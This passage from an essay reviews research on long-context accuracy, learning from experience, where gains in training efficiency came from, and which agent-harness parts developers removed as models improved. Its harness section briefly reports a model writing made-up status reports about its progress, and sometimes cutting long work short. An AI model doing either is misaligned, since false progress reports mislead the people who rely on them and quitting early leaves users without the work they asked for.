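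Models also score lower on longer inputs in other tests. In *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026), 26 models lost a median of 10.4 points between 32,000 and 128,000 tokens, partly because they invented more answers about things that weren't in the documents, though one model lost nothing. *ATLAS* (2026) tested models up to a million tokens and found that their scores diverged sharply beyond 128,000. Reasoning models scored higher on average at every length. Yen and colleagues found that some reasoning models did worse than their versions from before post-training, often because they ran out of space for their answer while stepping through every change. These findings are compatible because *ATLAS* compares different models, while Yen and colleagues compare versions of the same model.

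### Whether models improve with experience

Using a long text well is only part of learning from experience. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) tests the whole process on six series of related tasks. In one, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database and scores higher if it uses fewer queries. The database has hidden quirks, such as listing prices in cents for electronics and in dollars for everything else. An agent that remembers these quirks should need fewer queries for later questions.

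Each system worked through every series twice, once with its accumulated experience and once starting afresh on each task. The researchers divided the difference by the headroom, much like the share of failures removed by a fix:

| Model | Keeps the full history | Keeps its own notes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | 18.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | 7.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.2% | 9.4% |

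No system, including special memory software, beat the 25.4% result. With GPT-5.4, a product called Mem0, which picks out memories and retrieves the relevant ones, did as well as using the full history for about the same cost. Another system, ACE, gained only 8.6% and cost more than three times as much.

These percentages somewhat understate how well the systems learned. In a series about radio signals, the scoring counts transmitters from the first scan onward even if they hardly appear until much later, so even a perfect learner would fall short of the maximum. But the agents also made clear mistakes: when the tables and formats changed halfway through the database series, they often kept relying on what they had learned earlier, even after feedback showed that their answers were wrong.

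More capable models did not reliably learn more from experience. Gemini 3 Flash gained 16.4% from the full history, while Gemini 3.1 Pro, a larger and more expensive model, gained 6.2%, a difference too large to put down to chance. Claude Opus 4.7 gained 19.5%, less than the weaker Sonnet 4.6, though that gap could be noise.

### The dispute over learning on the job

In his February 2026 interview with Patel, Amodei argued that models may not need to learn on the job as people do. Broad training already gives them far more knowledge than any one person has. They also learn from what they read within a conversation, and a million tokens would take a person days or weeks to read. He described this as a slightly weaker and shorter-term version of how a new employee learns. He expected broad training and learning within a conversation to get AI most of the way to the level of a "country of geniuses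 in a data center", and thought they might be enough to reach it.

His main evidence came from coding. Engineers at Anthropic had stopped writing some kinds of code themselves, and few users complained that Claude lacked a year's experience at their company. The model can read a codebase that a new employee might need six months to understand.

Patel replied that coding is a special case because the codebase works as an external memory. Earlier decisions are all written down there, and few other jobs leave such a complete record. He gave the example of video editing, where his editors learn over several months what he and his audience like and which trade-offs he prefers. When he asks a model to choose the best clips from a transcript, it does "a seven-out-of-ten job", and he can't help it improve as he would an employee.

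Amodei thought a future system, which he guessed was one to three years away, could do the editor's job by using a computer as a person does. It would study the earlier interviews, the edit history and the online reactions, and ask Patel and his staff questions. In effect, it would assemble the kind of record that a codebase already provides.

One difficulty is that a million tokens is small for six months of work. Over about 130 working days, it allows roughly 7,700 tokens a day. That is about a dozen pages of text, with no room for the video, so the system would have to summarise or store the rest. Amodei said longer contexts are an engineering problem, and that models do worse on long texts partly because developers train them on shorter ones. Epoch AI's *The huge potential implications of long context inference* says context lengths have grown 30× a year, though Patel thought they had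 barely grown in the previous two years. Epoch AI also warns that very long contexts could be too slow or expensive without better hardware and algorithms.

Some of what an employee knows isn't written anywhere. In *The gap between a Helpful Assistant and a Senior Engineer*, the programmer ezyang describes three ways to give a model the background that a senior engineer has. Someone can write it all into the prompt, but must start again for each project. The model can gather it, but may have to talk to people. Or the model can learn by doing the work, which takes time because the only way to gain experience of releasing a feature is to release one. More optimistically, the AI newsletter Interconnects calls the matter "a systems problem rather than a learning problem". On this view, better software for collecting and retrieving information would do most of what Patel wants.

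The experiment by Asawa and colleagues offers some support for Patel's point about code. The best system improved a lot with experience at forecasting sales, but hardly at all at a series of tasks on one codebase. We would expect this if an agent can recover what it needs by rereading the code, although the agent may simply have failed to learn.

So far the evidence supports Patel's view that models don't learn well from experience. Nine months after the interview, leading models still lose accuracy over long texts and keep relying on outdated information, and *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) concludes that agents cannot reliably improve over long deployments. But that doesn't refute Amodei's larger claim that a great deal of valuable work can be done without this ability. He also thought developers had a good chance of solving the problem within a year or two. Asawa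 and colleagues tested only systems with fixed weights, so their results provide little evidence about methods that update the model as it works.

### "Capability contortions"

If a model's workarounds for a missing ability succeed often enough, people may forget that the ability is missing. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) call this use of strengths to cover for weaknesses "capability contortions" and argue that it creates a brittle illusion of general ability. They score models on ten abilities taken from research on human intelligence, each worth 10%. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%, but both scored zero on storing new long-term memories.

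Hendrycks and colleagues give two main examples, both about memory. Developers use long contexts in place of lasting memory, but this takes a lot of computation and fails when a task needs weeks of accumulated experience. They also use search to make up for unreliable recall. Hendrycks and colleagues think search also hides the lack of a memory that grows with a model's own private experience, which looking up documents can't replace.

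Khoja, who co-wrote the paper, and Hiscott expect ordinary research to close most of the other gaps, writing that general progress "is a tide that lifts many boats". The exception is lasting memory, which they think needs a breakthrough on the scale of the first reasoning models.

How much a missing ability should count depends on whether a workaround exists. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) rescores the same models using averages in which strengths don't offset weaknesses. GPT-5's working memory scores were 100 for text, 0 for sound, 25 for images and 50 for combinations of these. Their ordinary average is 43.8, but their geometric mean, which multiplies the scores together, is only 1.9. The geometric mean suits a job that needs all four abilities and offers no way around any of them, like the two-step job before its workaround. For a job that involves only text, even the ordinary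 average is too low.

*A bad definition of AGI*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, asks why step-by-step reasoning doesn't also count as a contortion, since it uses writing to make up for weak logic. Hendrycks and colleagues let GPT-5 reason this way but switched off external tools for the memory test, so its score of zero on that test was unsurprising. The reply argues that a test of intelligence should not depend on which parts of a system the testers choose to disable.

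The objection is a good argument against using the score to define intelligence. People also rely on notebooks and calculators, and step-by-step reasoning began as a prompt before developers trained models to do it. But the warning about hidden gaps holds up. On a recall test, leading models appear to handle half a million tokens almost perfectly, yet Yen and colleagues found some of the same models guessing where the cups were. If an engineer sees a nearly perfect score on factual questions, concludes that the model knows the facts and removes the search tool to save money, the model will start inventing answers again.

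## Studies of where gains in training efficiency came from

Prompts, harnesses and search tools are fixes that people add to a finished model. Developers also improve how they build models, with new network designs, better training data and faster training algorithms. Most of these changes aim at general efficiency rather than one weakness, but they raise the same question of whether a technique that helps a small model still helps one trained with a thousand times the compute.

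### Measuring a technique in compute

The formula for how long a fix stays ahead used a number *k*, the factor by which compute would have to increase to bring the same improvement. Researchers call this the compute-equivalent gain. If training a model to a certain level takes 8 × 10²⁰ calculations with the usual method and 2 × 10²⁰ with a new one, the new method's gain is 8 ÷ 2 = 4. Researchers often measure the level by the model's loss, which is how badly it predicts text that it didn't see in training.

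A gain measured at one size of training run may not hold at another. Here are three invented techniques:

| Calculations in the training run | Technique A | Technique B | Technique C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁸ | 3× | 2× | 1.5× |
| 10²⁰ | 1.5× | 2× | 6× |
| 10²² | 0.75× | 2× | 24× |

A developer who tested all three at 10¹⁸ would choose A and might drop C, even though C helps a large model more than A does. A and C are scale-dependent, meaning that their gains change with the size of the run.

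Only A fits the strong claim. Later models soon overtake B because they have far more than twice the compute, but B never becomes redundant, and C becomes more valuable with every generation.

### The search for a 22,000-fold gain

Anson Ho and colleagues (2024) analysed hundreds of language models and estimated that better algorithms made training about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. That is a gain of more than four orders of magnitude, while compute grew by about seven. These figures suggest a steady stream of useful inventions, which Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to identify in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025).

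The researchers first ran ablations, experiments that change one component at a time and measure the effect. They used a small Transformer, the kind of network behind nearly all of today's language models. They varied components such as the way the network encodes word order, the normalisation that keeps the values passing through it in a workable range, and the optimizer, the algorithm that adjusts the network's weights during training. Most changes improved training efficiency by less than 2×.

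The gains also overlapped. The separate gains, including the one from switching to the Transformer from an older design, multiply to 21.7×, but all the changes together brought only 7.9×. A technique evidently adds less once others are in place, even if the model gets no bigger.

Gundlach and colleagues then included published estimates for improvements they hadn't tested: about 2× for mixture-of-experts models, which run only part of the network for each token, 3× for better datasets, and 1.6× for better ways of splitting text into tokens. That gives 7.9 × 2 × 3 × 1.6 ≈ 76×, which is 290 times smaller than 22,000×.

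### Two changes that gained value with scale

Techniques like C in the invented table could explain the shortfall, because small experiments would understate them. Gundlach and colleagues tested this by training three kinds of network at many sizes: a modern Transformer, a "retro" Transformer without several later refinements, and an LSTM, a common design for language tasks before the Transformer appeared in 2017. An LSTM reads text one token at a time and carries a running memory forward, while a Transformer can draw directly on every earlier token.

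They fitted a curve to each kind of network:

loss − 1.9 = A × compute^(−α)

The 1.9 is their estimate of the loss that even a perfect model would have, because text is partly unpredictable. *A* and α are constants for each design. The gain from switching designs is the same at every scale if both have the same α, but grows with scale if the new design has a larger α.

The modern Transformer had an α of 0.093 and the retro one 0.089, so the later refinements hardly changed how the network scales. The LSTM's was only 0.067. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern Transformer to bring the left side of the equation down to 3.4, and 29 times as much to bring it down to 2.5.

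Another gain that grows with scale came from correcting a mistake about how to divide compute between a larger model and more text. Advice from 2020, known as Kaplan scaling, favoured larger models. Under that advice, a developer with ten times the compute would use about 5.4 times the parameters but only 1.9 times the text. The 2022 "Chinchilla" study found that both should grow equally, by about 3.2 times. The two recipes are about equally efficient in the range that Kaplan's team tested, but the Chinchilla recipe's advantage grows as runs get larger. Gundlach and colleagues calculated this gain from published formulas and did not measure it.

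They extrapolated these gains to the compute of a typical notable model in 2023, about 1.3 × 10²² calculations. Because the gains multiply, each one's share of the total is its logarithm divided by the logarithm of the total gain. The Transformer's share, for example, is ln 352 ÷ ln 3,360 = 72%.

| Change | Gain at 2023 compute | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352× | 72% |
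| Kaplan to Chinchilla scaling | 3.7× | 16% |
| Changes with a constant gain | 2.6× | 12% |
| All together | about 3,360× | 100% |

Two changes whose benefit depends on scale therefore account for 88% of the gains. A developer who stayed at 10¹⁶ calculations would have gained only about 20× from better algorithms, less than the 32× that Moore's law (the regular doubling of transistors on a chip) would bring in ten years.

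The total still falls 6.5 times short of the older estimate, though Gundlach and colleagues cite an argument that the older estimate may be about ten times too high. Their own figure is also very uncertain. Their largest networks had 29 million parameters, so they extrapolated across roughly five orders of magnitude of compute. Changing the gap between the two values of α by a quarter moves the total from 485× to almost 36,000×. Few researchers have studied how to scale up LSTMs, so better settings might also narrow the gap. But the two scale-dependent changes supplied most of the gains in every variation the team tried.

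Their share could be too low. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (August 2026), from the research organisation Forethought, points out that Gundlach and colleagues treat the gain from mixture-of-experts as a constant 2×. It cites two studies in which this gain grew with compute. One estimated a gain of 7× at 10²² calculations, and the other estimated 20× at only 10²⁰.

These results are evidence against the strong claim. The small refinements seem to keep their value in larger models, and the most important changes became more valuable.

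### Optimizers that may lose their lead

Most developers have trained language models with an optimizer called AdamW, which adjusts each of a network's parameters separately. Newer optimizers such as Muon and SOAP treat the parameters in a layer as a matrix and adjust them together. Papers introducing new optimizers have often claimed that these optimizers train models up to twice as fast as AdamW.

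*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared eleven optimizers, including AdamW, on models with 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters, after carefully tuning each one. Correcting only the learning rate in a widely copied AdamW recipe made training up to twice as fast. Many claimed speedups had therefore come from comparing a well-tuned new optimizer with a badly tuned old one.

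The best new optimizers were up to 1.4 times as fast as tuned AdamW on the smallest models but only about 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion parameters. At that size the advantage no longer showed up on benchmarks, where AdamW averaged 67.15% and Muon 66.98%. Wen and colleagues predict that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters.

In *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) think that poor settings on the larger models explain such declines. Small differences in loss correspond to large differences in compute. If loss is proportional to compute^(−0.05), a 2% difference in loss corresponds to about 2% ÷ 0.05 = 40% of the compute, enough to hide a real gain of 1.4×. Qiu and colleagues worked out how the settings should change as a network gets wider and deeper. Muon, Soap and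 a third optimizer, Shampoo, then stayed close to 1.4 times as fast as AdamW from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters, whereas the gain soon vanished when the settings were scaled wrongly.

This objection to the study by Wen and colleagues is plausible because, for their largest models, they predicted the best settings from smaller ones and fully checked the prediction only for AdamW. But the teams also used different amounts of text per parameter, which affects the speedup, so it remains unclear whether the gain shrinks or stays constant as models grow. Moonshot AI trained its trillion-parameter Kimi K2 with a variant of Muon, which shows that the method works at that scale but not how much compute it saved.

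A third comparison, *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025), found a different ranking again. Two other optimizers, AdEMAMix and MARS, did best by far on a model with 720 million parameters, while some simpler methods that had beaten AdamW on smaller models lost their advantage.

### Changes to the Transformer

In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021), Narang and colleagues tried to reproduce the gains claimed for more than 40 Transformer modifications in one shared set-up and found that most brought no improvement. In *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (2022), Tay, Dehghani and colleagues compared ten network designs and found that the best one could change with scale.

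In *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise with 19 newer modifications. They trained a model with each modification and an unmodified baseline on the same text with the same settings. They trained the baseline three times from different random starting points to see how much scores vary by chance.

At 1.2 billion parameters, only two modifications were reliably better than the baseline after a correction for the number tested. The better of the two, Softpick, raised the average benchmark score from 48.3% to 49.2%. The other, HybridNorm, broke down during training at 3 billion parameters in all three attempts. Five modifications were significantly worse than the baseline.

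Loss was a poor predictor of some of these failures. One modification, Sigmoid Attention, had a loss only 2.4% worse than the baseline's, but its average benchmark score was 16 points lower. Zhao and colleagues didn't tune the settings for each modification, so some might do better with tuning. Even so, a developer who skipped most of these ideas and waited for more compute would have missed very little.

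### A data filter that stops helping

The clearest example of a shrinking gain comes from filtering language models' training data. Much of this data comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and developers normally filter out the worst of it. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, trained models on a random sample of about 670 million tokens and on five filtered versions of that sample. The strictest filter kept 2.1% of the text.

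With little compute, training on the unfiltered text gave the worst results. But models with at least 330 million parameters, if trained for long enough, did better with the unfiltered text than with any filtered version. Small models seem to use up limited capacity on low-quality text, while larger ones can separate it from the rest and still learn something from it. Adding documents with their words in random order eventually improved a model with 330 million parameters, perhaps because words such as "France" and "Paris" still appeared together.

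Mohri and colleagues repeated the comparison with samples of up to 10 billion tokens and extrapolated to a collection of 240 trillion tokens. They predict that training on the whole collection would start to beat training on data selected by one standard filter at around 10³⁰ calculations. The largest run they cite used about 5 × 10²⁶, so reaching that point would take 2,000 times as much compute. If compute keeps growing 5× a year, that increase would take about 4.7 years (ln 2,000 ÷ ln 5).

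Here the compute-equivalent gain falls below 1, as Sutton expects of built-in human judgement. *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (2024), an earlier study of models that learn from captioned images, also found that the best filter depends on compute. Keeping only the top 10–20% of the data worked best with little compute and badly with 20 times as much. But the prediction for Common Crawl is a long extrapolation, and Mohri and colleagues tested only the first stage of training. They also expect false statements to remain harmful at any scale.

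### What separates 809 models

Controlled experiments cover a few techniques on fairly small models. For a broader view, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, analysed 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They used scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad benchmark of knowledge and reasoning, and fitted this equation:

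ln(score ÷ (1 − score)) = constant + 0.789 × log₁₀(compute) + period effect + developer effect + remainder

The period effect captures technical progress that all developers share, the developer effect captures one company's consistent advantage, and the remainder is specific to a single model. Dividing an effect by 0.789 gives the equivalent number of tenfold increases in compute. The effect for the latest period is 0.692, or about 0.88 tenfold increases (0.692 ÷ 0.789), so shared progress was worth about 7.5 times the compute (10^0.88).

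Developers differed in efficiency by far more than that. The most efficient needed about a sixtieth of the compute that small developers needed for the same score. Even after allowing for the developer and the release date, models at the 90th percentile used compute 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th.

These differences matter most for small models. The table splits two changes into their sources, in log-odds, the unit on the left of the equation:

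| Source | Best model: Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 | Smallest model scoring at least 15%: Flan-UL2 to Minitron 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Developer's own techniques | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Peculiar to the model | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total | +2.5 | +0.1 |

The best score, corrected for guessing, rose from 30% to 85% while training compute grew almost 5,000-fold. The growth in compute alone accounts for more than the whole rise. Mertens and colleagues attribute 80–90% of leading models' performance to compute. Below the frontier, better techniques cut the compute needed for a modest score by a factor of 50, or about 8,000 if small developers are included.

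The split is imprecise. Companies that spend the most on compute probably also spend the most on data and staff, and the equation may attribute some of the effect of that other spending to compute. Compute figures for the largest commercial models, including GPT-4.5, are outside estimates, although leaving such models out gave similar results. The main analysis also excludes reasoning models, whose gains came largely from a new kind of training.

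Developers often train a small model on a larger one's output, which researchers call distillation. The compute used for the larger model doesn't count towards the small model's total, so some of the efficiency that small models seem to gain from better techniques may actually come from compute used on frontier models.

### Better data or better models

Gundlach and colleagues didn't run experiments on datasets, and the equation for the 809 models has no separate term for data. Dwarkesh Patel and Han filled some of this gap in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (September 2026). They trained models using different combinations of public training recipes and public text collections, both from 2019 to 2025. The earliest recipe was GPT-2's. They scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks.

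At 10¹⁹ calculations, better data raised training efficiency 12.0× between 2019 and 2025, and better recipes raised it 3.7×. Multiplying these gives about 44×, but changing both together raised efficiency only 1.57× a year, or about 15× in total. The gains overlapped, as they did in the ablations by Gundlach and colleagues.

Patel and Han warn against concluding that research on models mattered little. They think its main contribution was making very large runs possible, by preventing training from breaking down or running out of memory. Their small runs couldn't measure this contribution. They also expect filtering to matter less for larger models, for much the same reason as Mohri and colleagues do.

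Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* also raises the possibility that most of what researchers have called algorithmic progress came from better data, or from a few scale-dependent changes. Both could be true, since their effects show up on different measures. Good maths data hardly improves a model's loss on ordinary web text, but it does improve its score on a maths benchmark.

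### Many targeted efforts under one name

If data drives progress, "general improvement" may be a misleading name for it. In *Large Language Models Are General — But Not That General*, AI researcher Andrew Ng writes that developers have used nearly all the open text on the web and now improve models piece by piece. To make a model better at one programming language or one area of medicine, they find or generate a lot of relevant text, then clean, deduplicate and paraphrase it. To teach a model to use a web browser, they build many simulated environments where it can practise a narrow set of tasks.

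*The Jagged AI Frontier is a Data Frontier* argues that training data explains where models are strong and weak. Models became good at code because programmers had published so much of it, along with its revision history and discussions of what to change. Developers then closed much of the gap in mathematics by collecting and generating text, up to a trillion tokens for one family of models. In the natural sciences, published papers leave out most of the failed experiments and daily decisions, so models have much less to learn from. According to the essay, models do well on what developers train them for and tend to fail on new tasks.

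Beren Millidge makes a similar point in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) by comparing two open models, Llama 2 and the newer Qwen3. Llama 2 was trained mostly on ordinary web pages, while Qwen3's training included vast amounts of artificial text about maths, code and factual questions. Llama 2 would probably answer questions about obscure forum posts from 2008 better than Qwen3, but benchmarks don't include such questions.

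On this view, a new model no longer needs an old fix because someone collected data to address that particular weakness. This matches Epoch AI's "contingent" world.

The usual reply, which Amodei gives, is that developers train on many tasks so that the model will generalise to others. The essay on the data frontier concedes part of this in its history of the field, noting that GPT-2 could do many tasks without special training and that GPT-3 could learn somewhat new ones from a few examples in the prompt. Ng also accepts that models generalise to a limited degree.

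More recent evidence for transfer is indirect. For example, MIT's study of work tasks found similar gains across most occupations, and o3 tends to check its programs against slow, simple ones. In both cases, outsiders can't rule out that the models were trained on relevant data.

Patel and Han's experiment provides slight evidence against transfer. One of their text collections, the Pile, mixes 22 sources, including medical papers, computer code and legal opinions. Models trained on it did worse than models trained on ordinary web pages that Reddit users recommended. Patel and Han suggest that the specialised material did little for benchmarks written in everyday English. However, these models were tiny, and larger ones may connect such different subjects better.

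Their main result supports the objection less than the paper's title suggests. Most of the datasets they compared were different selections from the same web archive, and they tested neither expert-written nor artificial text. The 12× gain therefore came mainly from choosing better web pages. That is progress from data, but it isn't piecemeal, because better selection helps with many tasks.

The objection is stronger for maths. When Mertens and colleagues repeated their analysis on a benchmark of hard maths problems, the gap between efficient and inefficient models grew from 41× to 186×. They suggest that some developers had targeted maths. Targeted work probably explains much of the progress in maths and code, where practice material is plentiful and answers are easy to check. It is a weaker explanation for gains on the thousands of ordinary tasks that few developers have looked at.

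### What small experiments can predict

Small experiments reliably predict a technique's gain at larger scale only if that gain is the same at every scale. They overstate the benefit of techniques like strict filtering and understate that of techniques like the Transformer. Testing at several sizes helps, but the dispute over optimizers shows that the trend across sizes can depend on the settings. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, the modifications that helped at 1.2 billion parameters and finished training at 3 billion still helped at the larger size, but their ranking changed.

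Academic groups can afford much of this work. Gundlach and colleagues ran their final experiments in three days on eight graphics processors, and Zhao and colleagues needed about three days on two eight-chip machines for each of their larger models. But Patel and Han's biggest runs were about 50 million times smaller than the largest run Mohri and colleagues cite. Only a few companies can check whether a result holds at the larger scale, and they seldom publish what they find.

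Targeted data may be easier for others to test. A team that wants a model to handle a certain kind of medical record can collect examples, train a small model on them and measure the change. Patel and Han credit Ryan Greenblatt, who writes about AI forecasting, with observing that automated researchers could do much of this work by training on different data and comparing the results. However, the filtering experiments suggest that the best data for a small model may not be the best for a large one.

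### Compute and ideas

The studies by Gundlach and Mertens are the best evidence that compute limits progress. Gundlach and colleagues show that measured algorithmic progress can continue without any new ideas. If developers adopted mixture-of-experts Transformers once and then only made them larger, the models' efficiency would appear to improve by about 63% a year relative to an LSTM. It would not improve at all relative to an ordinary Transformer, with the mixture-of-experts gain held at 2×.

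If compute stopped growing, that kind of progress would stop too. Using an earlier version of the same figures, Forethought estimates that algorithmic efficiency doubled about every 7 months as compute grew, but would have doubled about every 13 months if compute had stayed fixed at 10¹⁸ calculations. Almost all of that slower progress came from the switch to the Transformer.

Amodei attributes more of the gains to ideas. In 2025 he wrote that leading companies regularly find changes that improve efficiency by 1.2×, sometimes 2× and occasionally 10×, and guessed that these add up to about 4× a year. Steven Byrnes doubts this in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (February 2026). At that rate, efficiency would improve by a factor of thousands over seven years. Byrnes estimates that improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018, apart from the Transformer itself and the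 Chinchilla correction, probably total less than 10×.

He suspects that Amodei's figure counts some progress twice. If a company buys more chips, loses efficiency because they are harder to coordinate, and then recovers it through clever programming, the recovery may look like a better algorithm even though the company has only put its new chips to full use. The gains from such programming are also limited, since no chip can run at more than 100% of its capacity.

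Byrnes checks his account against nanochat, Karpathy's small training project, which matches GPT-2 for about $73. OpenAI spent roughly $43,000 in 2019, about 600 times as much. Byrnes suggests that the 600-fold drop in cost could break down into 6× from cheaper hardware, 5× from better learning algorithms, 2.5× from fitting the software to the chips and 8× from better data. He chose these figures to show that his account is plausible and did not measure them, and he calls himself "not remotely an expert" on the subject. Amodei also has access to results inside Anthropic that Byrnes can't see.

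Sutskever's prediction of a new age of research puts more weight on ideas than either of them does. Gundlach and colleagues offer some support for it. One change of architecture, to the Transformer, supplied nearly three quarters of the gains they could account for, so they suggest that future progress may depend on finding fundamentally new designs. Without the Transformer, matching a 2023 model would have taken hundreds of times more compute, which is three or four years of growth at 5× a year.

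The Transformer improved efficiency far less on the small training runs of its day than it does on today's larger ones. The Transformer and additional compute each made the other more valuable, so it makes little sense to divide the credit between them. Forethought adds that compute makes such ideas easier to find. At today's scale, even a badly built Transformer would beat an LSTM by an obvious margin. In a run of 10¹⁵ calculations, the advantage is so small that a badly chosen learning rate can hide it.

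## What developers report, and which engineering they keep

Whenever a new model comes out, teams that sell AI products have to decide which prompts and code to keep, and they can't wait for controlled experiments. Some publish their decisions, and their accounts cover long jobs, real customers and parts of harnesses that no researcher has tested. But these teams usually change several things at once, and most have a commercial interest in what they report. Anthropic sells a hosted harness as well as models, so not all its interests favour saying that new models need less help. An admission of failure, such as Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (April 2026), deserves more weight than a success story.

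### What Anthropic removed, and when

The most detailed account concerns a harness that builds whole web applications from a short request. In the version Anthropic made for Claude Opus 4.5, a planner agent expanded the request into a specification, and a generator agent built one feature at a time in stages called sprints. After each sprint, an evaluator agent clicked through the running application in a browser and sent the work back if it failed any criterion. In one test, which was to build a program for designing video games, the harness cost more than 20 times as much as a single agent. Its game was playable, but the characters in the single agent's game didn't respond to input.

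Anthropic's engineer first tried cutting most of the harness at once. The results got worse, and it was hard to tell which parts had mattered, so the engineer then removed one part at a time. Opus 4.6, released during this work, could build for more than two hours without sprints. The engineer kept the planner because without it the generator started building without a plan and produced fewer features.

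Anthropic also kept the evaluator, but now ran it only at the end. In a music program that cost $124 to build, it found that users couldn't drag clips along the timeline and that the record button didn't record. Anthropic concludes that an evaluator is worth its cost only on work the model can't yet do reliably alone. Anthropic's conclusions rest largely on one engineer's inspection of finished applications.

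| Model | What Anthropic cut | What remained or took over |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | About a tenth of the lines in Claude Code's standing instructions | Nearly all the other instructions |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Context resets | One continuous session with automatic compaction |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Sprints, and evaluation after each one | The planner, and evaluation at the end |
| Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Opus 5 | Over 80% of Claude Code's standing instructions | Shorter, more general instructions, and skills that the model opens when it needs them |

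The latest cut to the instructions is the largest, and Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) reports no measurable loss on the company's coding tests. An outside count in Product Compass' *Claude Fable 5 Prompting* roughly agrees on the size of the cut, with 2,686 words before and 830 after on Opus (69% fewer), or 514 with the memory feature off (81% fewer). Ten months earlier, the instructions had shrunk only from 188 lines to 169 for the new Sonnet 4.5, according to *Claude Code 2.0 System Prompt Changes* (2025).

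One of the rules Anthropic deleted for newer models was that Claude should write no comments in code by default, and never more than one short line. Anthropic knew the rule was wrong for some complicated code, but accepted this because older models wrote so many incorrect comments. It now instructs newer models to match the surrounding code. Older models still get the full set of rules, Cat Wu of the Claude Code team told Willison (2026) in *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team*.

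A finding of "no measurable loss" is only as reliable as the tests behind it. In April, Anthropic told Claude to write at most 25 words between tool calls and usually at most 100 in its final answer. Several weeks of testing found no harm. Anthropic ran a broader set of tests only after users complained about Claude Code, and one of those tests showed a 3% drop. Tests could also miss similar damage from deleting a useful instruction.

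New models also need new fixes. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5* tells customers to delete instructions to double-check work, because the model already does this and the extra checks waste tokens. But it recommends adding limits on answer length, the scope of the work and the use of helper agents. In Anthropic's tests of Fable 5, instructing the model to check every progress claim against tool results nearly eliminated made-up status reports.

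The tendency to stop work early, which led developers to add context resets, has returned in a milder form. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* warns that in very long sessions the model occasionally suggests a new session or cuts its work short, mostly when the harness shows it how many tokens remain. The guide recommends hiding the token count.

### Other teams' rebuilds

Manus, which makes a general-purpose agent, had rebuilt its agent framework four times by July 2025, according to *The harness is the car*. Its co-founder Yichao Ji compared model progress to a rising tide and said "we want Manus to be the boat, not the pillar". But he wrote that each rebuild came after the company discovered a better way to manage the model's context. The rebuilds may therefore reflect how little anyone knew about agent design as much as they reflect better models.

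Sometimes a new model makes an extra component worth adding. At Amp, a coding-agent company, Ball (2025) and his colleagues gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet several kinds of helper agent. Only the one that searched the code proved useful. The others did not, often because the main agent ignored them and did the work itself. Ball reports that this changed with Claude Sonnet 4.

As Claude models got better at playing Pokémon, notes became more useful to them and navigation aids became unnecessary. Anthropic reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet used a folder of notes mainly to copy down what characters said, and was still in the second town after 14,000 steps. After the same number of steps, Opus 4.6 had won three gym badges and kept a file of lessons from its failures. Anthropic also reports that earlier Claude models struggled with Pokémon FireRed even with navigation aids and other tools, but Fable 5 finished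 it using only screenshots.

### Whether the harness will disappear

In *The Bitter Lesson Ate Your AI Factory*, the software developer Zmiev (2026) argues that each new model makes the last workflow useless. In one of his examples, Fable 5 made good decisions but cost too much for routine work, so developers had a cheaper model do the work and ask Fable for advice. Opus 5.5 then made similar decisions at a fraction of the cost, so developers no longer needed this arrangement. Zmiev thinks people keep using such workflows for months after they stop helping.

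His list mostly records his own impressions, though he cites a test by Dan Luu of 26 instructions for testing software, in which agents with no extra instructions did well above average. He also makes large exceptions for small models that run on a user's own computer, for finding out what the user wants, and for many skills and guardrails. With those exceptions, he is close to saying that frontier models need less and less advice on how to work.

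McAteer (2026), in *The Evolution of the Agent Harness*, agrees that models keep taking over the harness's functions and that engineers then delete the parts that are no longer needed. He expects software for human attention to remain. He explains the history by comparing what a harness requires of a model with what the model can do. In 2023, programs such as AutoGPT let models work through long tasks alone. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time would complete only 36% of 20-step tasks (0.95²⁰). At 99% per step, it would complete 82% with the same loop. Better models can therefore also make a previously useless harness work.

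The advice for Fable 5 supports McAteer's prediction about attention. People have more to catch up on as agents work longer without supervision, and after hours of work the model may write summaries full of abbreviations and references to things the user never saw. Anthropic recommends instructing the model to write clearer summaries and adding a tool that shows the user important messages word for word.

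The engineer known as stdrc (Richard Qian), who led work on Moonshot AI's command-line agent Kimi CLI, rejects the idea that training will make harnesses disappear. 高 (2026), in *「说 Harness 会被淘汰的，肯定没做过工程」，Kimi 前 CLI 负责人戳破了 AI 圈最大的误解*, gives three reasons:

- Models learn to cooperate and use tools by practising inside a harness, so the harness has to come first.
- More capable models take on harder work, which needs more elaborate tools, much as human intelligence led to law and the internet.
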